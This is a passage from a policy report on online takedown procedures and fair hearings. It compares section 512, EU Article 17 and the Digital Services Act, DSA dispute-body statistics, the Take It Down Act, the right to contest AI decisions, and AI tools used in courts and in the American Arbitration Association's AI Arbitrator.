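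Meta could also adopt YouTube's middle tier, a tool that only finds copies and leaves its user to send a separate request for each one. This gives small creators much of what they need without letting someone claim a thousand videos with one false file.

### When software writes the notice

Older software for sending takedown notices mostly searched for titles or matching files on known pirate sites. Newer tools use AI to make more complicated judgments. The company Tracer, for example, has sent notices on Nintendo's behalf against AI-generated pictures of Mario and other characters. Its AI assistant looks for possible violations, gathers evidence and recommends what to do. Plagiarism Today notes that people still approve every action, but predicts that companies will drop that step as volumes grow. Its author runs a takedown service that relies on people, so he has a commercial interest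 in how it compares with AI tools.

The best-documented problem so far is notices about material that the recipient doesn't host. Automattic's *Transparency Report Update* (2026) says that a monitoring company called Enforcity sent it large volumes of these notices, generated by AI. Automattic processed 838 unusable reports from Enforcity in the second half of 2025, though it had repeatedly told the company that it did not host the material. That is only about five reports a day, but staff have to deal with each one, which takes time from genuine complaints. Automattic suspects that some companies earn money for each report, valid or not, but it offers no evidence about Enforcity's contracts.

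A person or company still has to sign an AI-written notice and in theory answers for it, but it is unclear whether a signer who never read the notice can "knowingly" misrepresent anything. Such a signer had no belief about the page in question. A court could therefore treat the signed statement of good-faith belief as false, or it could accept that the signer sincerely trusted the software. The second view would make ignorance a defense and protect companies that checked less. Plagiarism Today expects AI to give senders this kind of deniability. A company could also add a fair use step to its software and point to it in court, much as WCAC pointed to the video its employee had watched.

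A willful-blindness test would cover some of these senders. A company that keeps reporting missing pages after the host has corrected it several times can hardly claim it had no reason to check its notices. In *Enttech v. Okularity*, a court allowed a section 512(f) claim against a sender of automated notices to proceed, so using software is not a complete defense.

Even so, Automattic would probably lose such a case. Section 512(f) lets people recover losses that follow from a removal, and a notice about a page that does not exist leads to no removal. Automattic loses staff time handling the notice, but the rule does not cover that loss.

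Rights holders could reduce the incentive themselves by paying only for reports that lead to a removal. That would stop the notices about missing pages. It would work less well against false notices about pages that exist, because services remove most of what people report, and the sender would still get paid.

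## Which takedown laws give people a fair hearing?

A false notice about a real page succeeds when nobody asks the person who posted it. Lawyers have long argued about what a fair procedure must include, and in a 1975 article the US judge Henry Friendly listed eleven elements. Five matter most for takedowns:

- **Notice:** the target learns that someone has made a claim, and about what.
- **Reasons:** the decider explains which rule applies to which facts.
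- **A chance to answer:** the target can respond before losing anything.
- **A neutral decider:** whoever rules on the claim doesn't gain from either answer.
- **A remedy:** if the target is right, the material comes back or someone pays for the loss.

A specific reason for the takedown, a chance to respond, and a reviewer who can reverse the decision are each of little use without the others. A film critic who is told only that a review "violates our policies" doesn't know what to answer, and even a perfect answer is useless if the person who reads it can't restore the review.

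### The test in *Mathews v. Eldridge*

Full hearings are expensive, so US courts use a balancing test to decide how much procedure the government owes someone. The test comes from a 1976 Supreme Court case about George Eldridge, who received federal disability benefits. In 1972, a state agency reviewed his case and wrote to tell him it thought his disability had ended, giving its reasons and inviting him to send more evidence. Eldridge replied in writing, but his benefits stopped anyway. He argued that the Constitution entitled him to an in-person hearing before they stopped.

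The Court weighed three factors:

1. what the person stands to lose;
2. the risk that the current procedure will take it away by mistake, and how much an extra safeguard would reduce that risk;
3. the government's interest, including what the extra safeguard would cost.

Eldridge lost. In 1970 the Court had required a hearing before welfare payments were stopped, but disability benefits don't depend on poverty, so a gap in payment would usually do less damage. The decision to end disability benefits also rested mainly on medical reports, which people can dispute in writing. Eldridge could still have a full hearing later and collect back pay if he won, although that took more than a year.

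The two sides also disagreed about error rates, much as YouTube and its critics do. By one figure, reviewers reversed 58.6 percent of the decisions that people appealed to a hearing; by another, they reversed 3.3 percent of all decisions. The Court said that bare statistics rarely settle whether a procedure is fair.

The second factor can be estimated with rough arithmetic, though courts don't do this. Suppose 3 percent of takedowns are wrong, each wrong one costs the target $500, and an automatic message asking for the target's side would prevent half of them. The message would save 0.015 × $500 = $7.50 per claim, so it is worth sending if it costs less than that. A $50 legal review of every claim would not be worth it, because even catching every mistake would save only $15 per claim.

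Hearing from both sides helps more with entitlement errors than with matching errors, because only the parties may know about a license or a family quarrel.

### Why the test does not bind platforms

The Constitution's due process clauses restrain the government, not private companies. In 2019 the Supreme Court held that a private nonprofit running public access television channels in Manhattan was not acting as the government. A federal appeals court reached the same conclusion about YouTube in 2020.

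Section 512 doesn't change this, even though Congress wrote it, because a service may ignore a notice if it gives up the safe harbor. In a 1978 case, a warehouse wanted to sell a woman's stored furniture to cover unpaid charges, as New York law allowed. The Supreme Court found no government action because the state had permitted the sale but not ordered it.

In the Take It Down Act, a 2025 US law on intimate images, Congress orders platforms to remove the images, and a federal agency can punish platforms that don't. A user whose lawful picture was removed would therefore have a better argument than under other takedown laws that the government had taken it down, although the platform could reply that it made its own judgment about the request. For other removals, people get only the procedure that a statute or the company's own rules provide.

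### Four laws compared

| | Section 512 (US, copyright) | Article 17 (EU, copyright) | Digital Services Act (EU, illegal content and platforms' own rules) | Take It Down Act (US, intimate images) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Notice to the target** | After removal, for hosted material | Not spelled out | By the time the restriction starts | None required |
| **Reasons** | None required from the service | Claimants must justify their requests | Facts, rule, use of automation, ways to appeal | None required |
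| **Answer before the loss** | No | Sometimes, because filters should block only clear cases | No | No |
| **Neutral decider** | A judge, if the claimant sues | A person at the platform, then an outside body or a court | Platform staff, then an outside body or a court | None provided |
| **Remedy** | Return in 10 to 14 business days unless the claimant sues | Return after a successful complaint | Platform must undo its own mistakes; outside rulings don't bind it | None provided |
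| **Action against abusers** | Damages for knowing lies | Left to national law | Platform must stop processing notices from repeat abusers for a time | None provided |

Article 17 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive applies to services such as YouTube that store and promote large amounts of material their users upload. It makes them directly liable for infringing uploads unless they have tried hard to get a license, to keep out works that owners have identified, and to remove infringing uploads when notified. In practice, keeping works out usually means filtering uploads. The services must give users a way to complain, and a person has to review decisions to remove or block uploads.

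Poland asked the EU's Court of Justice to strike down the filtering duty as a threat to free expression. In *Poland v. Parliament* (2022) the Court kept the duty but limited it. It said a filter that can't adequately tell lawful uploads from unlawful ones would be incompatible with free expression. It also said platforms can't be required to block material if they would have to make their own legal assessment to know it was unlawful. Under that rule, our critic's review should not be blocked automatically in the EU, because no filter can settle whether ninety seconds of film is fair criticism.

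Germany has detailed legal rules for this. If a filter is about to block an upload that combines less than half of a film with other material, the uploader can mark the use as legally permitted. The video then goes online while the platform considers any complaint, which it must decide within a week. The critic could use this procedure, but a pirate who adds a few jokes to a stolen clip could use it too. German law therefore lets trusted rights holders demand an immediate block after a person has looked at the upload.

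The Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied in full since February 2024, covers far more than copyright. Under the text (Council of the EU, 2022), hosting services must give reasons for removing a post, hiding it from other users, cutting off its income or suspending an account. They must state the facts, the legal or contractual ground, and whether software detected the post or made the decision. They need to name the complainant only where strictly necessary, which protects complainants who fear the person they reported.

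The DSA also puts less pressure on hosts to remove material. Under section 512, a host that ignores a properly completed notice loses its protection even if the claim is debatable. Under the DSA, a notice gives the host legal knowledge of illegal content only if a diligent host could see the illegality "without a detailed legal examination." So *L*, the host's expected cost of leaving disputed material up in the earlier formula, should be close to zero when the claim is hard to judge.

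Larger platforms must also give users at least six months to appeal decisions internally for free. Both the people who write posts and the people who report them can appeal. Article 20 of the DSA (reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman) requires platforms to give reasons for each decision on an appeal. Qualified staff must supervise these decisions, which can't be made by automation alone. Users can also take a dispute to an out-of-court body certified by a national regulator, and platforms pay most of these bodies' costs.

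Unlike section 512, the DSA requires platforms to warn people who frequently send obviously unfounded notices and then suspend the processing of their notices. This could stop a company like Enforcity, which reports under its own name, but it would do less against someone with 65 accounts.

### What happened to 165 million appeals

The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users appealed 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' internal systems in the DSA's first two years. Platforms reversed 30 percent of them, or almost 50 million. In the first half of 2025, platforms made 99 percent of their moderation decisions under their own terms rather than the law. A statute that covered only illegal material would have given almost none of those users a hearing.

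Like YouTube's dispute figures, the reversal rate leaves out everyone who didn't appeal. But the reversals are better evidence of mistakes because the platform itself changed its decision, whereas a YouTube uploader can win because a claimant let 30 days go by. Some platforms may still restore a post because that costs less than examining it.

The outside bodies see a tiny fraction of these disputes. The Commission counted just over 1,800 disputes reviewed about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025. The platforms lost 52 percent of the closed cases. Numbers have grown quickly since. Appeals Centre Europe, one of nine certified bodies, received nine times as many eligible disputes in March 2026 as in April 2025. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) counts more than 24,000 disputes over those twelve months, of which about 12,400 fell within its remit. Copyright is outside that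 remit, so the film critic would have to look elsewhere.

The Centre asks the platform for the post or other evidence, and if nothing arrives within 30 days it may make a default decision for the user. By the end of March 2026, it had made 10,285 decisions:

| Result | Decisions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed, platform overturned | 1,714 | 17% |
| Reviewed, platform upheld | 1,193 | 12% |
| No content from the platform, default win for the user | 7,378 | 72% |

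Users won 88 percent of the time overall, and 59 percent of the time when someone at the Centre looked at the material. Only the lower figure is about whether platforms had decided correctly, because the higher one mostly measures how often they failed to respond.

Even the 59 percent depends heavily on one kind of case. Nearly half of the reviewed disputes (1,433) were about posts that users had reported as hate speech and platforms had left online. The Centre overturned the platform in 70 percent of those disputes and 48 percent of the rest. Many of the hate speech cases came from campaign groups, which choose strong examples and know the rules.

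Another body, User Rights in Berlin, shows a similar gap. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports that User Rights found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4 percent of concluded cases, but in only 72.1 percent of those with a substantive legal review. Eder and Russo work for User Rights, and their co-authors work for Tremau, which sells moderation software and advice, so they all have an interest in the system's success. They still disclose its weak point, which is that User Rights had to decide without the information it needed in 66 percent of the cases where it expected the platform to supply the restricted content.

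### Only the platform has the file

How often a body can review a dispute depends on who holds the evidence. Anyone with a link can check a post that is still online, and the Centre does this when a platform sends no evidence, but after a removal only the platform has a copy.

| Type of dispute | Cases | Reviewed on the evidence | Platform overturned after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts left up | more than 3,200 decisions | more than 2,100 | 63% |
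| Posts removed | nearly 1,800 decisions | nearly 600 | 52% |
| Accounts suspended | more than 5,000 eligible disputes | fewer than 150 | 35% |

The missing files could change these rates a lot. The Centre would have overturned about 17 percent of the removals it dealt with if the platforms were right about every removed post they didn't send, and about 84 percent if they were wrong about all of them. For suspended accounts, the same calculation gives a range from 1 to 98 percent, so the data can't show how often platforms suspend the wrong people.

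Suspensions also hurt people most, since they can cut them off from friends, photographs and income. Meta sent the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible suspension disputes about Facebook and Instagram. The Centre says platforms sometimes can't find the content even when users have supplied the agreed details, and sometimes send only the text of the user's profile. Platforms also sometimes argue that the DSA's dispute rules don't cover suspensions for repeated violations, but the Centre rejects this argument.

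Platforms have a partial excuse, because a suspension may rest on a pattern over several months, while the Centre asks for the last post that broke the rules. Eder and colleagues add that some companies keep their moderation records in separate systems and struggle to put together a user's history. But if a company can't assemble the record behind a ban, it can't explain the ban to the user either.

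### Winning without getting the account back

The dispute bodies' decisions don't bind platforms, which only have to engage with them in good faith. A user who wins by default at the Centre therefore has a ruling made without considering the merits, which the platform can decline to follow, whereas a default judgment in court can be enforced.

User Rights tracks how platforms then handle the disputed content. Eder and colleagues report that TikTok handled content in line with the body's view in nearly 90 percent of cases, against around 13 percent for Meta's platforms. Those figures include cases in which the body agreed with the platform. The rate at which complainants got what they asked for was 69 percent at TikTok and under 7 percent at Meta.

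Some users get their posts back. A Czech photographer complained in December 2025 that Facebook had removed an artistic nude with the nipples blurred, as Meta's rules allow. The Centre agreed, and Meta restored the picture in March. The Centre also reviewed more than 1,000 disputes that three campaign groups brought about posts left online. It sided with the groups in 68 percent of them, but it knows of only a handful of those cases in which a platform carried out its decision.

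In the maze experiment, creators complained far more once they could go to a dispute body, but the platform in that experiment had to obey the body's decisions. In *The DSA's Sleeping Giant is Waking Up*, Hughes (2026), who runs the Centre, treats the rising caseload as proof that people will use these bodies once they know about them. Hughes concedes that frustrated users write in every week about suspensions the Centre couldn't review. If winning a dispute keeps making no difference, people may stop complaining even though the platforms are no more accurate.

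Speed is another problem. The Centre took 65 days on average, several times longer than the counter-notice process under section 512. Platforms can shorten the wait by reconsidering their decisions at the start of a case, which they did in 35.8 percent of the cases User Rights completed. The rate was over half at one platform and about 2 percent at another.

The hearings can also leave out the author of the disputed post. When a user asks the Centre to have another person's post removed, the Centre's published procedure provides for messaging the complainant and the platform but doesn't mention the author. The author would get reasons and a right to appeal only if the platform then took the post down. The Centre's reviewers would therefore judge a joke or a quotation without hearing from the person who posted it.

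### The Take It Down Act since May 2026

People whose intimate images are published without their consent have often had to beg websites to remove them, and AI tools that turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes have made the problem worse. The U.S. Congress's *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) makes it a crime to publish such images and gives victims a way to have them removed. The person shown, or someone authorized to act for them, sends the platform a signed request that identifies the image, gives contact details and states a good-faith belief that it was published without consent. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies.

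Section 512 at least requires a sworn statement about the sender's authority. Under the new Act, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) says, platforms don't have to check whether a claim is true or even who is making it. The Act has no counter-notice, no process for restoring an image and no penalty for knowingly false requests.

The removal duty also covers more than the crime does. To convict someone of publishing an image of an adult, prosecutors must show, among other things, that it wasn't a matter of public concern. The removal procedure omits that condition. If a news photograph of a naked protest counts as an intimate depiction, a person in it could therefore demand its removal even though publishing it was no crime.

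It is also unclear whether the Act requires platforms to remove AI fakes on request. Its criminal provisions distinguish "intimate visual depictions" from "digital forgeries", but its removal procedure mentions only intimate visual depictions. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), a court could therefore conclude that platforms needn't remove fakes. A court could also read a forgery as one type of intimate depiction, which fits the Act's definitions better. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency that enforces the procedure, says it covers fakes.

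Enforcement began on May 19, 2026. FTC's *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026) warns of civil penalties of $53,088 per violation. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Puts Tech Companies on Alert for Nonconsensual Images Law* (2026) reported that the agency's chairman had written to more than a dozen companies eight days earlier, including Amazon, Apple, Meta and TikTok. The FTC then sent warning letters to 12 companies offering "nudify" tools, which make fake nude pictures of real people. The FTC's template for these letters says staff have reason to believe that the site has not complied. NCOSE's *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum* (2026), from a group that campaigned for the law, also celebrates the first seizures of web domains under the Act.

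All of this pushes platforms toward removing posts. The FTC (2026) opened a website for complaints about platforms that ignore valid requests or have no request process, and in September FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) encouraged victims to use it. Both kinds of complaint are about removing too little. The agency also suggests giving each request a tracking number so that victims can follow its progress, but it suggests nothing similar for people whose posts are removed.

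The threshold formula shows how strong the pressure to remove images is. If the FTC fined a platform for one in every 1,000 valid requests it ignored, each ignored request would cost the platform about $53 on average. If a wrongful removal cost it $1, as before, the platform would remove any image with more than a 1.8 percent chance of qualifying. If the FTC fined it for one in 100, the threshold would fall to about 0.2 percent. A counter-notice under section 512 can reverse this calculation, but this law has no equivalent.

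Platforms have some room to refuse a request. The Act punishes only a failure to "reasonably comply," and its immunity covers good-faith removals where facts make the unlawful publication apparent. A platform could argue that refusing an obviously false request is not such a failure, and that the immunity would not cover removing the post. But refusing would mean taking a risk to protect a stranger's post, and few companies have much reason to do that.

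Critics therefore expect people to abuse the Act. Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (2025) warns that enforcement could be selective and quotes President Trump telling Congress, "I'm going to use that bill for myself too." Tech Policy Press's *The Take It Down Act is US Law* supports fast removal but warns that false requests could lead to censorship of consensual sexual material and discredit the law. *The TAKE IT DOWN Act Becomes Law* (2025), from NNEDV, a network of US domestic violence organizations, welcomes the Act's powerful tools but raises concerns about survivors' privacy and protected expression.

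No one knows yet how often this happens. Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* notes that the Act doesn't require platforms to publish any figures, and asks them to do so voluntarily. The DSA requires platforms to report on notices, appeals and reversals, and to indicate how often their automated tools make mistakes. Because the Act's procedure has no appeals, it can't produce even a dispute rate, which would be weak evidence of how often takedowns go wrong.

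### When waiting is the harm

There is a good reason for the 48-hour rule. A nude picture of a sixteen-year-old can reach her whole school in an afternoon, and no later ruling can make her classmates forget it. A hearing before removal would keep the picture up for several more days and might force the girl to argue with the person who posted it.

Rights holders make a similar argument about money, because by the time a pirated football match ends, the damage to the broadcaster is done. The US Copyright Office concluded in its 2020 report on section 512 that the system had tilted against copyright owners, who have to keep reporting new copies of the same work. It also criticized the counter-notice timetable, because two weeks is a long time to keep lawful speech offline and leaves an owner little time to prepare a federal lawsuit.

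US constitutional law has long allowed the government to act before holding a hearing in an emergency. In 1908 the Supreme Court let Chicago seize and destroy poultry it believed was rotten without first hearing from the warehouse that stored it. The warehouse could sue afterwards, and the city would have to pay if the poultry had been fit to eat.

We can rewrite the formula from the start of this report to count the parties' losses instead of the platform's. Let *V* be what the victim loses each day that a harmful post stays up, and *S* what the speaker loses each day that a lawful post is down. Removing first does less damage when the chance that the claim is valid is above *S*/(*S* + *V*). For the film review, the studio and the critic might lose similar amounts, so the threshold is about 50 percent. For an intimate image, the victim's loss might be 100 times the speaker's, so the threshold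 is about 1 percent. Hosts use thresholds near 1 percent for nearly everything, which is about right for intimate images but much too low for film reviews.

But the argument for speed applies only to the first decision. A review after removal harms the victim far less than one before it, because the image is offline while the reviewer considers the case. Congress could have kept the 48-hour deadline and added a review afterwards, as the Supreme Court expected in the poultry case.

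The Regulatory Review's *The Promise and Limits of the TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026) suggests that Congress may have left out a counter-notice on purpose, to avoid victimizing people a second time. That is a strong reason not to copy section 512. Under section 512's rules, a man who posted his former girlfriend's pictures could get them restored by sending a form, unless she sued him in federal court within about two weeks, which would usually put her name on the public record.

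Review would avoid this if the image stayed down while an independent reviewer looked at it and the poster didn't learn who had complained. The DSA already limits when platforms can reveal a complainant's name. If the poster and the complainant know each other and disagree about consent, the reviewer couldn't settle the case without asking the victim, so the image could stay down. Reviewers could still correct easy mistakes, such as a request from someone who isn't in the picture.

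### A right to contest AI decisions

Jennifer Urban, who led the studies of takedown notices, later used section 512 as a test case for a right to contest decisions made by AI. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, observed that companies and governments were using AI for university admissions, loans and the distribution of COVID-19 vaccines. American proposals for regulating AI focused on checking whole systems in advance. Kaminski and Urban argued that people should also be able to contest decisions about themselves, including those made by private companies.

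The American tradition of due process offers two arguments for a hearing. A hearing can catch mistakes that a general audit would miss, because the person affected knows facts that aren't in the data. It also treats people as entitled to an answer when someone makes an important decision about them. Both arguments apply whether a government or a bank is deciding, although constitutional law treats the two differently.

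They sort the ways of contesting a decision into four models, according to two choices. Lawmakers can write a detailed rule in advance, with forms and deadlines, or a general standard that someone interprets later. They can also provide only a procedure, or combine it with a substantive right, which determines who deserves to win. Existing laws illustrate the combinations:

| | Mainly procedure | Procedure plus a substantive right |
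|---|---|---|
| **Detailed rule** | Section 512 | US Fair Credit Billing Act, on credit card errors |
| **General standard** | The right to contest automated decisions in the EU's data protection law | The EU's right to have search engines drop outdated links about oneself |

Section 512 sets out its procedure in great detail, yet hardly anyone sends a counter-notice. This suggests that a detailed procedure doesn't make a right usable if following it exposes people to a lawsuit.

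The credit card law is equally precise, but it lets the cardholder keep the money during the dispute, whereas the film critic loses the video. A cardholder has 60 days to write to the bank about a billing error. The bank must acknowledge the letter within 30 days and resolve the matter within two billing cycles, or 90 days at most. Until then, it can't collect the disputed amount or report it as overdue.

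Card disputes are an imperfect model. A bank wants to keep its customers and can often pass the loss on to the shop, so it has reasons to be generous that a video platform lacks. Shops complain that some customers dispute charges for goods they received. Protecting one side until the hearing always does the other side some harm, which is why the credit card approach would be dreadful for intimate images.

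A more general objection is that few people will use any such right. People with time, confidence and good English will use it most, and winning one case doesn't repair the system that produced the error. Regulators might achieve more by testing a random sample of decisions. Kaminski and Urban want both. A random audit could find that a lender wrongly rejects 3 percent of applicants, but it would help only the rejected applicants in the sample. The others would need a way to ask for a new decision.

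They would also need to know that there was something to contest. A YouTube creator can see that a video is gone, but someone whose job application never reached a human reader may assume that another candidate was better. A right to contest doesn't help that applicant unless the employer has to say that software made the decision and explain why it decided as it did.

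## Which disputes are being handed to AI?

Job applicants aren't the only people who may not know that software helped decide something about them. Since February 2026, some judges in Los Angeles have had an AI tool to help them research civil cases, and the people in those cases may never find out. The tool doesn't decide anything, however. AI can take on more or less of the work of settling a dispute:

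| What AI does | Who decides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sorts or researches cases | A judge | Court pilots in Los Angeles, Quebec and England |
| Drafts the decision | The person who edits and signs the draft | The AI Arbitrator, for business disputes in the US |
| Decides, subject to appeal | Software, unless someone objects | Content ID, and much moderation on large platforms |
| Decides the appeal | Software | EU law forbids large platforms from leaving appeals to software alone |

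Takedown systems reached the third row years ago, while courts and arbitrators are still mostly in the first two.

### Research and sorting in the courts

The company Learned Hand makes the Los Angeles tool, which combines models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Route Fifty's *California judges are testing a new AI clerk* (2026) reports that Riverside County is also testing it, under a $10,000 agreement. Staff attorneys there mostly use it to draft research memos, which help judges reach their decisions. The company said it tests the tool for bias and accuracy but had not published any results. LAist reports that documents obtained by the news organization CalMatters suggest courts could later use the tool in criminal cases.

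Quebec's Superior Court was more cautious. Its *AI Pilot Project* (2026) describes separate assistants, including one for the Civil Code, one for bankruptcy law and one that checks citations. The assistants could not open case files, so judges had to paste in excerpts or type questions. The court's evaluation, *AI Pilot Project Report* (2026), lists only 17 responses after two months and 60 test questions for the assistants that work from documents. If an assistant got one answer in 100 wrong, a 60-question test would show no errors more than half the time.

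Scottish Legal News' *England* reported in June 2026 that the Ministry of Justice would test AI in the Crown Court in England, which hears serious criminal cases. The AI would analyze case material, do legal research and identify cases that are ready for trial. In October, the judiciary of England and Wales issued a position statement allowing AI to support court work but not replace judges' decisions, according to Scottish Legal News.

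Picking out the cases that are ready for trial is a form of triage, or sorting cases before anyone decides them. It leaves the verdict to the court, so it fits the judiciary's statement, but it can still hurt people. If the software wrongly marks a case as not ready, a defendant may spend longer in custody and a victim may wait longer to testify. Neither can easily object to a ranking they have never seen. To catch these mistakes, someone would have to check a sample of the cases the software ranked lowest.

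Parties in court cases don't choose whether the judge uses AI. They can present evidence, usually before they lose anything, and they can appeal, but they generally can't recover damages from the judge for a mistake. In August 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Judge allegedly outsourced entire ruling to AI and still can't be sued* reported that a US federal court had upheld judicial immunity in such a case.

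People who bring claims are using AI too. In June 2026, Computer Weekly's *Artificial intelligence-based law firm wins in court* reported a victory for a firm that English regulators had approved a year earlier. Cheaper lawyers would help people with good claims who can't afford to sue, but they could also swamp the courts with claims, as automated notices swamped online services.

### One case before the AI Arbitrator

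In arbitration, the parties to a dispute agree to let a neutral outsider settle it instead of a court. The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a nonprofit, is one of the main US providers. On November 3, 2025, it opened its AI Arbitrator for two-party construction disputes that can be decided from documents alone. It has since added commercial cases. Despite the name, a human arbitrator issues every decision.

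Suppose a drywall subcontractor says a builder owes it $18,000 for extra work, and the builder says nobody approved the work. The American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026) set out what happens:

1. The subcontractor files a short claim online and pays $2,500.
2. The builder has 10 business days to agree to the process and respond. If the builder refuses, the subcontractor gets the fee back. If their contract calls for AAA arbitration, the case moves to the ordinary procedure.
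3. The subcontractor has 10 business days to send its evidence, the builder has 10 to answer, and the subcontractor has 10 more to reply.
4. The AI summarizes each side's claims, evidence and legal authorities, and the parties can correct the summaries.
5. The AI drafts an award, which is the arbitrator's decision, with brief reasons.
6. A human arbitrator, whom the AI picked from the association's roster, can approve, edit or rewrite the draft. The arbitrator signs the final award.

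A party that suspects the arbitrator of bias can object, and the association will then appoint someone else. Once the award is out, the parties have 10 business days to request corrections, but the arbitrator can fix only clerical, typographical or calculation errors and can't reconsider who should have won.

The drywall company keeps its claim and the builder keeps its money until the award, whereas a film critic loses the video before being heard. The builder can also lose without being heard, because a case continues if a party that agreed to the process then sends nothing. But the builder has at least agreed to take part, unlike the target of a takedown.

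The parties can use the summaries to catch misreadings. If the AI overlooks an email in which the builder's site manager approved the extra work, the subcontractor can point it out. The parties can't check the AI's reasoning in the same way because, according to the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator*, they see neither its analysis of the key issues nor its draft award. They therefore can't tell whether the human arbitrator rewrote the draft or signed it unchanged. The law firm Travers Smith thought parties would like to know this about each case.

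Written evidence has limits too. If the site manager approved the work in conversation, the subcontractor may have only a written statement as evidence, and nobody will question either witness. This is a bit like the license that a studio's marketing department emailed to the film critic, but here both parties know in advance which evidence the arbitrator will consider, so a subcontractor whose case depends on a conversation can refuse the process.

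The $2,500 fee discourages weak claims. The association initially limited construction claims to $25,000, according to the National Law Review, so filing cost at least 10 percent of the amount in dispute. In the earlier formula for when a false claim pays, the sender's cost, *c*, was close to zero for a takedown notice. With *c* at $2,500, a baseless $18,000 claim is worth filing only if its chance of success is above about 14 percent. The fee also discourages honest people with small claims, since it would use up half of a $5,000 debt unless the arbitrator made the other side pay it.

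The association and the arbitrator aren't liable for anything they do in a case, so the party that loses because of a mistake bears the loss. Unlike a host under section 512, the arbitrator has no liability to avoid by favoring one side. The association also charges the same fee whoever wins, but it needs businesses to keep choosing it.

Bridget McCormack, who runs the association and was chief justice of Michigan's Supreme Court, thinks the main advantage may be that people feel heard. In The Verge's *The surprising case for AI judges*, she described the AI telling each side how it understands the dispute and asking whether it got that right. She cited research showing that people trust a process more, even when they lose, if they feel heard and understand the result. Her point is a fair criticism of busy courts and a stronger one of YouTube, where creators called disputing pointless because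 the claimant decides. Her case for AI would be stronger if the parties could see the analysis it gives the arbitrator.

### Projected savings and actual cases

The American Arbitration Association advertises that its AI arbitrator saves 35 to 45 percent in cost and 20 to 25 percent in time, and its website describes similar figures as "early results." The original figures can't have come from finished cases, because the association was already giving them before the service opened. *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* (October 13, 2025) attributed them to "early testing." The service had one case on its docket in February 2026, according to The Verge, and had not issued its first award as of March, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026).

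Other companies describe the savings more cautiously. McKinsey, the consulting firm that helped build the tool, says in *Modernizing a 100-year-old business model with AI* that the tool "may help" the association resolve cases faster. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke describes the savings as expected in *The AI Arbitrator*.

The association's claims about speed are also hard to reconcile. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) reports the association's estimate that the tool can cut a case from 60–75 days to 30–45. That is a reduction of 40 to 50 percent, about twice the 20 to 25 percent the website advertises. The website's figure would bring the case down to only 45–60 days.

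Even that would require the parties to hurry. If both sides of the drywall dispute use all their time, the response and the three submissions take 40 business days, or eight weeks. The parties then review the summaries, and the arbitrator has up to five more business days, so the case would last more than 63 days. The AI can shorten the reading and drafting, but most of the timetable is time allowed to the parties. They can shorten it by filing early, since each deadline runs from the previous filing.

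One case is also a tiny share of the 580,000 that the American Arbitration Association says it received in 2025. *Excitement, Tinged With Skepticism, Over AAA's AI Arbitrator* (Simson, 2026) reported in March that many lawyers were excited about the tool but reluctant to be the first to use it. Quinn Emanuel attributes the slow start partly to the need for both sides to agree.

The association tested the system on completed cases before launching it. In a presentation titled *Practical Exposure to AI*, its chief technology officer said the benchmark is parity with humans, not perfection (Didia, 2026). Arbitration is confidential, so outsiders can't collect awards and run their own test, as researchers did with takedown notices. They would need the association to publish its test results and how often arbitrators change the draft.

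### Agreeing in advance

People can agree to use the AI Arbitrator in a contract, before any dispute begins, or after one has started. Two construction companies can negotiate such a clause, but people who sign up for a phone plan or a social network can't. The association expects to expand eventually into consumer and employment disputes, according to Bloomberg Government. The National Law Review reported that it planned to expand next into disputes between insurers and health care providers, which are numerous and often small.

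The Verge's interviewer pointed out to McCormack that most people encounter arbitration in contracts they haven't read. McCormack answered that people are more likely to get a hearing in arbitration than in court, and that her association checks companies' consumer clauses against its fairness standards. A better chance of a hearing is a real advantage when many people can't afford to go to court, but it doesn't make consent to an unread clause meaningful. The company that writes the clause also chooses the forum for every future customer. Consumers would have more say if they could accept or refuse the AI process after a dispute arose, when they know what it is about.

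The American Arbitration Association's *The AAA AI Arbitrator* describes a separate tool, the Resolution Simulator, which one party can use alone to get a simulated decision for planning or negotiation. It works from only that party's version of events, as a service does when it receives a takedown notice. The decision isn't binding, so the harm is limited to bad advice, unless the party treats the simulation as a prediction and settles a good claim for too little.

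### How much can an arbitrator delegate?

Courts have only begun to rule on how much of a decision an arbitrator can leave to AI. In *LaPaglia v. Valve*, a customer of the video game company accused an arbitrator of using ChatGPT to decide their dispute. In December 2025, a federal court in California dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction without ruling on the accusation. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* reported in June 2026 that a Canadian court had set aside an award for relying too much on AI. One question in the article is how anyone could detect such reliance when the award contains no obvious mistakes, such as invented citations.

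US courts can overturn an arbitration award only on narrow grounds, such as misconduct, bias or an arbitrator exceeding their powers. David Horton, a law professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bloomberg Government that an invented citation alone probably wouldn't be enough to overturn one. Amy Schmitz, of Ohio State University, doubted that courts would enforce an award that no human had signed. But the 1925 federal arbitration law tells courts to enforce arbitration agreements as written, so parties who chose a purely automated decision could argue that the court should respect their choice.

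In January 2026, California's Senate passed a bill that would bar arbitrators from delegating decisions to generative AI. Horton warned that federal arbitration law might override a complete ban. Even under a ban, an arbitrator could accept every AI draft without changes and still claim to have made the decision. How much a human signature matters depends on how carefully the person reads the draft.

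### When software hears the appeal

Moderation decisions belong in the third row of the table when software removes a post or closes an account and a person reviews the decision only if the user appeals. The EU's Digital Services Act allows software to make first decisions without human review, but not to decide appeals that way.

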